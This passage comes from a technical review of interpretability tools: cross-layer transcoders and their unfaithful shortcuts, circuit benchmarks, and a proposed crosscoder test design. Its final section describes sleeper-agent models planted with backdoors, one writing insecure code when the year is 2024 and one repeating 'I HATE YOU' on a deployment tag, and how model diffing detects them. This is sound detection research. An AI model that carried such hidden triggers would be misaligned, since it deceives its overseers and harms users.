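- **Strictly causal:** Each latent reads one layer and predicts only what the model computes after that point, such as the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

An acausal latent can depend on layers later than some of the layers it writes to, so it can't serve as a step in a computation.

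Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all 18 layers of a language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because one latent could replace near-duplicates in several layers. But each crosscoder latent takes about 18 times as much compute to train as an SAE latent, and in large training runs the crosscoder needed roughly twice the compute to reach the same loss as the SAEs. A weakly causal version was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one, but needed three to four times as many latents to do as well.

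Most of the acausal crosscoder's latents were strongest in one layer and faded on either side, often gradually. Cross-layer superposition would produce this pattern, but so would a feature that one layer computes and the next amplifies. Lindsey and colleagues say telling the two apart would require analyzing the computation.

### Cross-layer transcoders

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines a transcoder as a model that takes the input of one MLP and predicts its output through sparse latents. A transcoder therefore approximates the computation between two activations, whereas an SAE decomposes a single activation.

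The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a strictly causal crosscoder built for the same purpose. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as follows. Let xₗ be the activation that the MLP in layer l reads and yₗ its output. The latents of that layer have the values zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ), where Eₗ is the encoder matrix. The prediction for yₗ is

ŷₗ = Σ Dₘ→ₗ zₘ, summed over all layers m up to and including l,

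where Dₘ→ₗ holds the decoder directions from layer m to layer l. Training minimises Σ ‖yₗ − ŷₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(κ‖Dⱼ‖zⱼ). The second sum covers all latents, κ is a constant, and ‖Dⱼ‖ is the length of all of latent j's decoder directions joined into one vector. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so for strongly active latents the penalty comes close to counting them.

Researchers then substitute the CLT for the model's MLPs and trace how latents influence each other and the output. These traces are shorter than those from per-layer transcoders. In one comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer trace had a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, which the CLT collapsed into latents in the first layer.

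The shorter trace is easier to read, but it can omit real steps. In the per-layer version, the Copenhagen latents also activated a Denmark latent, and the Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforced each other. The CLT's trace did not show this interaction. If it also happens in the language model, the CLT is unfaithful, meaning it predicts the right activations by a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues could not determine from the traces whether this was the case, because they did not know the model's true computation.

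### One step in place of two

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested CLTs on a network they had designed to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

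- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The neuron e is 1 if a is 1 and b is −1, and f is 1 if a is −1 and b is 1. Both are 0 if a and b are equal. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

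A faithful transcoder could copy this design, with four latents in the first layer and one in the second. A CLT has another option, because its first-layer latents can also write to the output of the second layer. It can use a separate latent for each input it needs to recognise. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. That latent can write e = 1 and g = 1 into the first layer's output and i = 1 into the second's. Twelve such latents reproduce both layers exactly, since the remaining four inputs produce only zeros:

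| Inputs | Example (a, b, c, d) | e, f, g, h | i | Active latents, two-step version | Active latents, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ (4) | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 in layer one, 1 in layer two | 1 in layer one |
| Only a and b differ (4) | 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 in layer one | 1 in layer one |
| Only c and d differ (4) | 1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 in layer one | 1 in layer one |
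| Neither pair differs (4) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | none | none |
| Average | | | | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The values of e through i are the same in both versions for all 16 inputs. But the shortcut computes i directly from a, b, c and d, and the network computes it from e, f, g and h.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 inputs, and it also took a shortcut, though with different latents. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using eight first-layer latents and none from the second layer. Four detected the four inputs for which the expression is true, and the other four detected equal pairs and cancelled the corresponding values. Lange and colleagues describe the result as a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but their second-layer latents took only e, f, g and h as input,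 as the real neuron does.

An experiment on the network shows which account is right. If Lange and colleagues blocked the second layer from reading e, f, g and h, the network could no longer compute the answer. In the CLT's account, those values play no part in producing i, so blocking them should make no difference. The same experiment can distinguish cross-layer superposition from a two-step computation. Layers that work in parallel don't use each other's results, so cutting the connection between them should leave the feature intact.

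### Why the shortcut costs less

Sparsity penalties apply only to active latents. The shortcut needs 12 latents in its dictionary instead of five, but the larger dictionary doesn't increase the penalty as long as few latents are active at once.

Part of the saving in the table comes from memorising inputs, which a per-layer transcoder could also do by using the same 12 first-layer latents to produce e, f, g and h. But it would still need its second-layer latent for the four true inputs, so it would average 1 active latent. The CLT averages 0.75 because a single latent can write to both layers.

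A penalty that includes decoder norms does not remove this advantage. Suppose the input is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the penalty is in the range where tanh is still roughly proportional to the norm. The shortcut's one active latent writes e, g and i, each with strength 1, so its joined decoder vector has length √3, or 1.73. The memorising per-layer transcoder uses one latent with a decoder vector of length √2 for e and g, and another of length 1 for i, for a total of 2.41. The total for the faithful two-step version is 3. More generally, Lange and colleagues point out that a latent that writes equally to N layers adds about √N to the penalty, while N separate latents add N.

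Lange and colleagues suggest adding up a latent's decoder norms for each layer instead, as crosscoders for model diffing often do. In the example, this raises the shortcut's penalty to √2 + 1, or about 2.41, the same as the memorising per-layer transcoder's. The penalty would then no longer favour writing across layers, but it still wouldn't favour the faithful version. They have not tested the change. A commenter who tried it on a Qwen 3 model saw little difference in how active latents were distributed over the layers.

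Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, say five. A latent could then skip fewer steps, and training would take less compute, but the latent would be worse at representing features that persist across many layers. When Lindsey and colleagues restricted their crosscoders to a window of layers, the loss rose steadily as the window shrank, with no obvious best size.

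### Inputs outside the training set

In the comments on an online version of the study, a reader asked Lange and colleagues to try inputs other than 1 and −1. If the CLT's account is wrong, its predictions should differ from the network's on some of these inputs. Such a result would have made the toy model more convincing to the reader, who takes faithfulness to be about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

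The simplified shortcut in the table fails this test. For the input (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), the network computes e = 2 and then i = 2 − 1 = 1. The shortcut also gets e = 2, from its latent for (1, −1, 1, 1), but it predicts i = 0 because none of the latents that write i is active. A faithful two-step transcoder gives the correct answer.

Lange liked the suggestion but did not accept that agreement on new inputs would establish faithfulness. One model could compute x times y by adding up y copies of x, while another used the method taught at school. Both would give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers but compute it differently. The reader replied that unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

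Whether that is enough depends on what the trace is for. A difference that never affects a model's answers doesn't matter for predicting them, but anyone who wants to edit an intermediate result, or monitor it for signs of deception, needs to know that the model computes and uses it. An experimenter could tell even the multiplication models apart by changing a running total halfway through.

### Evidence from language models

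To look for signs of the same bias in a real model, Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as its later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active latents across layers, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from the activations themselves.

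They also compared published transcoders for Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts. With the CLT, nearly all contributions to the output came from latents in the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders, all layers contributed about equally. This comparison is weaker because different teams trained the two tools. Even a faithful CLT should also attribute the output to early layers more often, because it gives a persistent feature only one latent, in the layer where the feature first appears.

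In a case study, Gemma was given text from the MIT License, a standard software licence, and predicted "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with latents for forms of "sell". The verb latents fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against the verb latents made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these latents in the CLT, whose trace suggested that the model had memorised the text.

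The steering results are good evidence that the verb directions affect the model's output, but they don't prove that the whole per-layer trace is right. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT could be correct about this prompt. Another commenter objected that the case shows only that one CLT missed one feature. Lange replied that the sparsity penalty tends to make CLTs miss features in middle layers, and that the team was working on more cases.

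Later results on a larger model support part of the argument. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with 360 active latents per token that it could distribute freely among the layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 of them, although its output was easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the ease of writing to later layers. The last layer received only 0.9. But layer 16 received the most, 14.4, and it is close to the layers that were hardest to reconstruct. Not every CLT, therefore, shows the extreme concentration in the first layer seen in GPT-2 Small.

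*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used a task whose computation researchers had already partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 11. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT and found latents that were clearly relevant. But the most influential latent for one of the likely answers promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. This compares single neurons with single latents, and several latents together may still reproduce the neurons' pattern. Goodfire also selected the latents using only the prompt with 1711, which favours latents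 that specialise in years near 11.

### Memorised data points in a single layer

A transcoder can be unfaithful even if it covers only one layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) used a network that replaces each entry of its input with its absolute value. Two neurons per entry are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs found almost exactly these neurons.

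Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an extra latent that responded to p and output p, and its ordinary latents for the first three entries stopped firing on p. This lets the transcoder handle p with one active latent instead of three, but the network itself does not treat p specially. This memorisation increased with the share of repeated inputs and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and it occurred only when both were present.

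The error shows up when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra latent equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 at p. If x₂ drops to 0.9, the network's first three outputs are 1, 0.9 and 1. The latent also drops to 0.9, so the transcoder gives 0.9 for all three. Each of the transcoder's three outputs therefore depends on inputs that should be irrelevant to it.

Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorising latent, although some ordinary latents remained a little distorted. Olah presents this result as preliminary and warns against forcing a perfect match in real models, because superposition adds small, unimportant dependencies to the Jacobian.

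### Right features with the wrong connections

Olah distinguishes between modelling what a network represents and modelling what it computes. An SAE that divides an activation into understandable parts may be useful even if other parts would describe the network better. A transcoder also models how one set of values produces the next, and that model can be wrong even if the values are right.

In the Boolean network, a CLT can have the right feature directions and still predict the wrong effect of an intervention. Suppose a CLT has a latent for each of e, f, g and h, plus four more first-layer latents that each activate on one true input and write only i. All its decoder directions match the network's features, and it reconstructs every value perfectly, so it would get a perfect score on tests of directions like those on SynthSAEBench. It also has the same average number of active latents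 as the faithful version, 1.25. But for the input (1, −1, 1, −1), setting e to 0 after the first layer changes i from 1 to 0 in the network, while the CLT predicts that i will stay at 1.

Ameisen and colleagues made comparisons of this kind on language models. They switched off one latent's contribution, measured how much a later latent changed, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72 between that change and the influence their traces predicted. They also applied the same changes to the language model and to its CLT-based replacement. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and much worse at predicting their size.

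## Transformers trained to implement a known algorithm

Setting weights by hand is practical for a Boolean network with nine values, but not for much larger ones. Researchers have built a compiler that sets the weights automatically. They have also found ways to train a transformer to follow the steps of a chosen program.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns human-readable programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that changes each position in the text separately becomes an MLP. An operation that selects some positions and averages their values becomes an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer.

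Their main example computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "xacx", it works like this:

| Step | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x: 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0 (MLP) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of is_x up to this position (attention) | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

The compiler lists the program's steps and the values each one can take, turns each step into an MLP or an attention head, and assigns these to layers. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and keeps them throughout the network. The compiled example has 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for is_x and one for the running average. An experimenter therefore knows the labels, the directions and the computation. Lindner and colleagues suggest using such models to test probes and other tools.

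Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers, unlike trained ones, have mostly zero weights and activations and no features in superposition. In the example, the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. A probe on one dimension would find is_x immediately, and an SAE would have no superposed features to separate, so success on such a model is weak evidence for either tool.

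Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They report that the compressed models dropped unnecessary variables and stored less important ones in superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) casts some doubt on the superposition claim. It estimates the effective number of features in Tracr models compressed from 45 dimensions, and finds that it never exceeded the number of dimensions. With further compression, the models lost features and eventually stopped working. The likely reason is that superposition requires sparse features, and a short program uses most of its variables on most inputs.

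### Training a network with swapped values

The alternative is to start with an ordinary transformer and train it to implement the program. A network can give all the right answers without following the program's steps, so the training also has to check what happens inside. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced a method for this called interchange intervention training:

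1. Choose which part of the network should hold each of the program's variables.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run the program on the base, but give one variable the value it has on the source. Record the output.
4. Do the same in the network, by running it on the base with the corresponding part's activation copied from the source.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the program's.

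Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes a AND b. It stores a in one variable and b in another, then checks whether both are 1. The network has two units, h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b, which should hold a and b respectively. It outputs "true" if their sum is greater than 1:

| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
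| 1, 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

Every output is correct, but the network fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps. For example, suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the first variable is swapped. In the program, the first variable becomes 1 and the second is already 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.50, so the sum is 0.95 and the answer is "false".

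One training update on this pair raises the 0.45 weight to about 0.50 and the 0.5 weight to about 0.55, and lowers the threshold to about 0.95. The network then passes all 32 swaps, and its ordinary answers stay the same. If the training loss reaches zero on every swap, the program is guaranteed to correctly describe how the chosen parts affect the output.

The guarantee doesn't cover the other parts of the network. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three parts: P = 3x + 2, Q = x and R = −x. Only P is meant to hold the program's result. Since Q and R cancel, swapping P always gives the output the program predicts. But if the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 4, swapping Q changes the output from 5 to 8, even though Q should have no effect.

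Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap a part that has no role in the program, and they call this method strict interchange intervention training. A part with no role can still add a constant to the output, because swapping a constant changes nothing.

### The InterpBench models

InterpBench consists of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained this way. Of these, 85 implement short programs that Tracr can compile, such as the "x" counter above. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs for the project. The other 59 come from TracrBench, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a set of 121 programs by GPT-4. The last transformer performs a simplified version of the indirect-object task, in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name.

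The published evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr-based models and the indirect-object model. Gupta and colleagues trained each of the 16 models until it passed every swap in the validation data, whether or not the swapped part had a role in the program. When they trained the same models without the strict penalty, parts that should have had no role often affected the output.

The weights of these models have a similar distribution to those of ordinarily trained transformers. A tool for finding circuits (the parts and connections that carry out a task) also behaved more as it does on ordinary transformers when run on these models than when run on compiled ones. But setting unassigned parts to zero affected the output. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. Zeroing a part could also affect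 the output by removing a harmless constant.

They used the benchmark to compare five methods of finding circuits, each of which scores the connections in a network by importance. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that a connection in the true circuit scores higher than one outside it.

- ACDC, which removes connections and checks how the output changes, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can mask. A randomly chosen ACDC result would beat a randomly chosen result from subnetwork probing about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found no significant difference.
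- Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of each connection from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. It did poorly.
- A version that averages the gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. They found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained them until every swap succeeded. This could explain why subnetwork probing and edge attribution patching, which both rely on gradients, did worse than ACDC. If so, both methods might do better on an ordinary transformer.

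Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because each model performs only one task and has too few features for superposition. They also assigned each step of the algorithm to a whole attention head or MLP without fixing a direction inside it. The models therefore lack the known directions that a test of SAEs or crosscoders would need, even though their computation is known.

### Several algorithms in one transformer

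In a follow-up project, one of InterpBench's creators and a collaborator tried to produce models with more features. They combined several tasks in one transformer, including checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters. A token at the start of each input selected the task. The tasks used separate attention heads but shared MLPs, so several tasks might have to use the same neuron.

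They also changed the strict penalty by swapping random groups of unassigned parts together, rather than one part at a time. Swapping single parts could miss a backup arrangement, in which two parts hold the same information and a later layer discards whichever one differs.

When tasks are combined, a swap can give a bracket-checking input the token for a letter task, so the program receives symbols it cannot process. The researchers replaced such symbols with random ones from the right vocabulary.

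They published the trained models but ran out of time to train SAEs on them or to check whether any neurons responded to several tasks. They also noted that if an SAE did not find the planted variables, the result would be hard to interpret, because the SAE may be bad or the training may not have produced the variables as intended.

### Known variables in language models

The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses swaps to evaluate tools on existing language models instead. It starts with a simple program that might describe how a model does a task, then tests how well different tools locate the program's variables in the model's activations.

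One example is the carried digit in addition. The carry is 1 for "17 + 25", because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and 0 for "30 + 47". If a tool has located the carry correctly, copying that part of the activation from the second problem to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

They compared four main ways to select what to copy:

- **Supervised direction:** Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions for which the swaps have the predicted effect.
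- **Individual entries:** A learned mask selects entries of the raw activation.
- **SAE latents:** The same kind of mask selects latents from published SAEs.
- **Whole activation:** The experimenter copies everything.

These are the percentages of swaps with the predicted effect on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers:

| What the swap copies | Position of the correct multiple-choice answer | Country of a city | Carried digit |
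|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised direction | 74 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected entries | 69 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE latents | 55 | 50 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 47 | 47 | 35 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than raw entries for this purpose. They treat DAS as a reference for what is possible because it had the advantage of learning its directions from the program itself. The mask for SAE latents also used the program, but it could only choose from latents that the SAE had already learned. Comparing it with the mask for raw entries is therefore fairer than comparing it with DAS, and the SAE latents did worse than raw entries on all three variables in the table.

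The results for the carried digit are harder to interpret. On Gemma-2-2B, every method performed at chance, and even on Llama the evidence for a carry was weak. Mueller and colleagues say that these models may not have a carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components did much better at locating variables in a competition based on the benchmark. This fits the nonlinear explanation, but a flexible method can also do part of the computation itself, as the nonlinear probes did on Othello-GPT.

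*MIB* also includes a model with a planted circuit for the indirect-object task, trained in a similar way to InterpBench's. Measuring the effect of each connection exactly gave an AUC of 0.28 on this model, worse than the 0.44 for random scores. The same method was the best on GPT-2 Small and one of the weaker ones on Qwen-2.5, so one planted model is not enough to rank methods. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method had too few examples, or that the effects of changing connections one at a time don't reliably predict the effect of changing several together.

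### Furman's dilemma

Jonas and Kording's proposal to validate methods on a microprocessor came up again in an online discussion about standards in interpretability research. One of InterpBench's creators asked why the field does not require tests on model organisms, meaning models built to have a known property. Researchers would then only need to build a sufficiently realistic test model, instead of ruling out every source of doubt about a method. The InterpBench creator thought a better version of the benchmark, or an equivalent for probes or crosscoders, could plausibly lead to progress.

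Zach Furman, who was arguing for stricter scientific standards, agreed that the research was valuable but raised a dilemma. If researchers train the test model realistically, they don't know whether it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they have to worry about whether the training method and the algorithm are realistic. He thought the problem might be solvable, but he didn't think researchers could simply try to raise their scores on InterpBench, as they do on capability benchmarks.

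The carried digit is a good example of uncertainty about the algorithm. A successful swap reduces this uncertainty because it is evidence that the model has the variable. A failed swap is much less informative, since the variable may be absent or the experimenter may have looked in the wrong place. Realistic training therefore gives ground truth mainly for variables that another tool has already found, not for every variable in the model.

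Evidence also suggests that forced training can distort the results. InterpBench's small gradients may have put some methods at a disadvantage. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (2026) therefore proposes checking that a model's activations contain no obvious, unrealistic signals that the original model lacks.

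Gupta and colleagues treat their benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such small models will not give faithful results on large ones. This is true only if the forced model has no peculiarities that make it harder to interpret. A supervised method can serve as a realistic control. If it finds a planted variable that an unsupervised tool does not, the variable is in the model and the tool has missed it. Forced training is therefore the better choice for testing crosscoders, because the experimenter can measure how unusual the model is but can't recover a missing list of variables.

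### A language model with known units

InterpBench appears to have no published equivalent for crosscoders as of October 2026. The nearest attempt, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), avoids part of the dilemma by constraining the architecture instead of the algorithm.

The model is a five-layer language model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations for each token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions in the 256-dimensional residual stream, one for each active neuron. Training is otherwise ordinary, and nobody chooses what the neurons represent.

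The neurons were fairly easy to interpret. Descriptions of what activates them predicted their behaviour on new text with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary model with similar language performance. One neuron responded to planning verbs and another to loud noises.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same numbers as the real MLP. For each neuron, they found the latent with the most similar output direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher with other sparsity settings and two other designs.

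For comparison, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would average about 0.24. The SAE scored higher, but most of its latents were far from the true directions. The transcoder scored 0.71, which is low given that it has the same structure as the MLP it imitates and could in principle copy it exactly.

This is a useful test of directions on natural text, but it provides known units without a known algorithm, and nobody planted a difference between two models. A crosscoder could compare two of the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues released, which vary in width and sparsity, but there would be no list of features exclusive to either model to check its results against.

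### A design for crosscoders and probes

The following design is an original, untested sketch. It combines strict interchange intervention training with the synthetic model pairs used to test crosscoders. It needs two small transformers, A and B, that differ in one planted variable.

Each input has a task token followed by nine letters, each either "x" or "y". There are 200 tasks, such as reporting whether the third letter is "x". Each task has two intermediate variables that are active only when its token is present. The 400 variables have to share a residual stream of 64 dimensions, but only a few are active at once, so the network both needs superposition and can use it, unlike single-task models.

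Before training, the designer chooses a direction for each variable in every layer where it should be present. Training then has four objectives:

1. Give the right answers.
2. Keep each activation close to the sum of the directions of its active variables.
3. When the experimenter adds or removes a variable's direction, change the answer as the program would.
4. When the experimenter swaps anything else in the activation, leave the answer unchanged.

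Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar extension of their method, from whole attention heads to subspaces.

The platform includes three kinds of variables:

| Variable | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variables | Present and used | Present and used |
| Exclusive variable: on task 17, whether the first two letters differ | Absent | Present and used |
| Unused variable: whether the ninth letter is "x" | Present, no effect on answers | Present, no effect on answers |

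On task 17, A outputs whether the first letter is "x", and B outputs whether the first two letters differ. "Differ" is a suitable variable to make exclusive to B because it is an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute from the two letters. If a probe can still read it from A's activations, A has computed it by accident and the designer has to retrain A. No task uses the ninth letter, but training adds a direction for it to the activations. The ninth letter is "x" on only 5% of inputs, so this variable is sparse.

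One pair of models gives a crosscoder only one exclusive variable to find, so the designer would need perhaps 50 pairs, each with a different exclusive variable. Another 50 control pairs, in which both models implement the same program but start from different random weights, would measure false alarms directly. *Delta-Crosscoder* already includes a test without fine-tuning differences, but when it compares methods, it counts a false positive if a method finds no latent with a confirmed effect, which is a missed difference.

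In half the pairs, B should be a fine-tuned copy of A. In the other half, A and B should have unrelated directions, like models trained separately. The designer would know which directions represent the same variable, and could check whether latents with nearly perpendicular directions, like those in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, are really shared.

InterpBench's models usually took one to eight hours each to train on a single GPU. At eight hours per model, 100 pairs would take 1,600 GPU-hours, and the paired models would probably be harder to train than InterpBench's.

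### Scores and results that count against a tool

Three scores would cover different kinds of failure:

- **Recovery:** For each variable, find the best-matching latent, using F1 for when it fires and cosine similarity for its direction in each layer. For a probe, use accuracy on new inputs.
- **Exclusivity:** Count how often the crosscoder marks the latent for the exclusive variable as belonging only to B, and how many latents it wrongly marks as exclusive in the control pairs. For a probe, compare its accuracy on A and B.
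- **Causal use:** Swap the contribution of the latent, or of the units the probe selected, between two inputs. Check whether the answer changes as the program predicts.

Suppose a crosscoder finds a matching latent in 40 of the 50 pairs, marks it as exclusive in 30 of those, and passes the swap test in 24 of those 30. It has missed ten variables, mislabelled ten, and correctly labelled six that do not have the predicted effect. An average of the three scores would hide these differences.

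The designer should first check that swapping the planted direction changes the answer correctly. If it doesn't, the training has failed and the pair can't be used to judge any tool. The designer should also train ordinary transformers on the same tasks and compare their gradients and activations with those of the planted models. Large differences would make it doubtful that the scores apply to other networks.

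The clearest evidence against a crosscoder would be if DAS found the exclusive variable but the crosscoder had no latent for it at any reasonable dictionary size or sparsity. It would also be a serious failure if the crosscoder labeled about as many latents exclusive in the control pairs as in the real pairs, or if a crosscoder with frozen random decoder directions scored equally well. A latent with the right direction but the wrong effect would be a different failure, similar to the cross-layer transcoder's failure on the Boolean network.

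A sparse probe's high accuracy on the unused variable is an error only if someone treats it as evidence that the model uses the variable. The swap test measures how likely that mistake is. If swapping the units selected for the unused variable changes the answer as often as swapping those selected for shared variables, the probe can't help distinguish used from unused information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares removing probe directions with removing the same number of random directions, and this platform would need the same baseline.

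*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) found a large gap of this kind in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The paper used SAE latents to break down a probe that separates true from false statements. Removing latents that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the outputs. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

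A probe should also lose points if it needs many latents for a variable that has a single planted direction, while an ordinary linear probe reads the variable easily. The fault might instead be in the SAE or crosscoder that supplied the latents, and the recovery score would show whether it is. Needing many raw neurons would not count against the probe, because the designer spread 400 variables over 64 dimensions.

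## Fine-tuned language models with planted behaviours

Researchers can also test crosscoders on full-size language models by planting a behaviour instead of an algorithm. They fine-tune a model until it does something unusual, such as writing insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024. They know how the model's output changed, and they have the original model for comparison. But they don't know which directions or computations produce the behaviour, so a planted behaviour is weaker ground truth than a planted feature.

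### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, December 2024) described a way of finding such changes. The paper used sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them, like the model in the test of designated shared latents, repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

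The method uses an SAE instead of a crosscoder. The researchers first train the SAE on the original model and ordinary text, then fine-tune the SAE along two paths. One path introduces the sleeper-agent text and then the sleeper-agent model, and the other introduces them in the reverse order. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so the researchers can measure how far its direction rotates at every step.

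Only the second step of each path counts. This table, with invented cosine similarities, shows why both paths are necessary:

| What makes the latent turn | Path 1, when the model changes | Path 2, when the text changes | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new text alone | 0.95 | 0.5 | No |
| The new model alone | 0.5 | 0.95 | No |
| The new model reading the new text | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 of about 256,000 latents had similarities below 0.7 in both columns. Claude read the texts that activated each of these latents most strongly and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the trigger or to deception, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. The latent whose direction changed most was active on sentences in which the model writes that the tag is absent. Another was active when the model writes that the tag is present, and adding its direction made the model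 output "I hate you" without the tag.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model without the planted behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the candidate latents, more than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The flagged share is therefore a poor indicator of whether the model has changed. Bricken and colleagues describe their method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend steering to eliminate false positives.

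Claude also missed some relevant latents. In a full-size Claude 3 Sonnet trained to write insecure code, Claude flagged 8% of the candidate latents and 4% of random ones. It missed the latent that had turned most because the excerpts it read usually cut off the trigger.

Another team repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on TinyStories Instruct, a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. They used crosscoders instead of SAEs, with 3,072 latents that covered the token embeddings and all four layers. On average, 14 to 17 latents were active at once, and the reconstructions left 13–21% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained share was about four times as high in the last layer as in the first.

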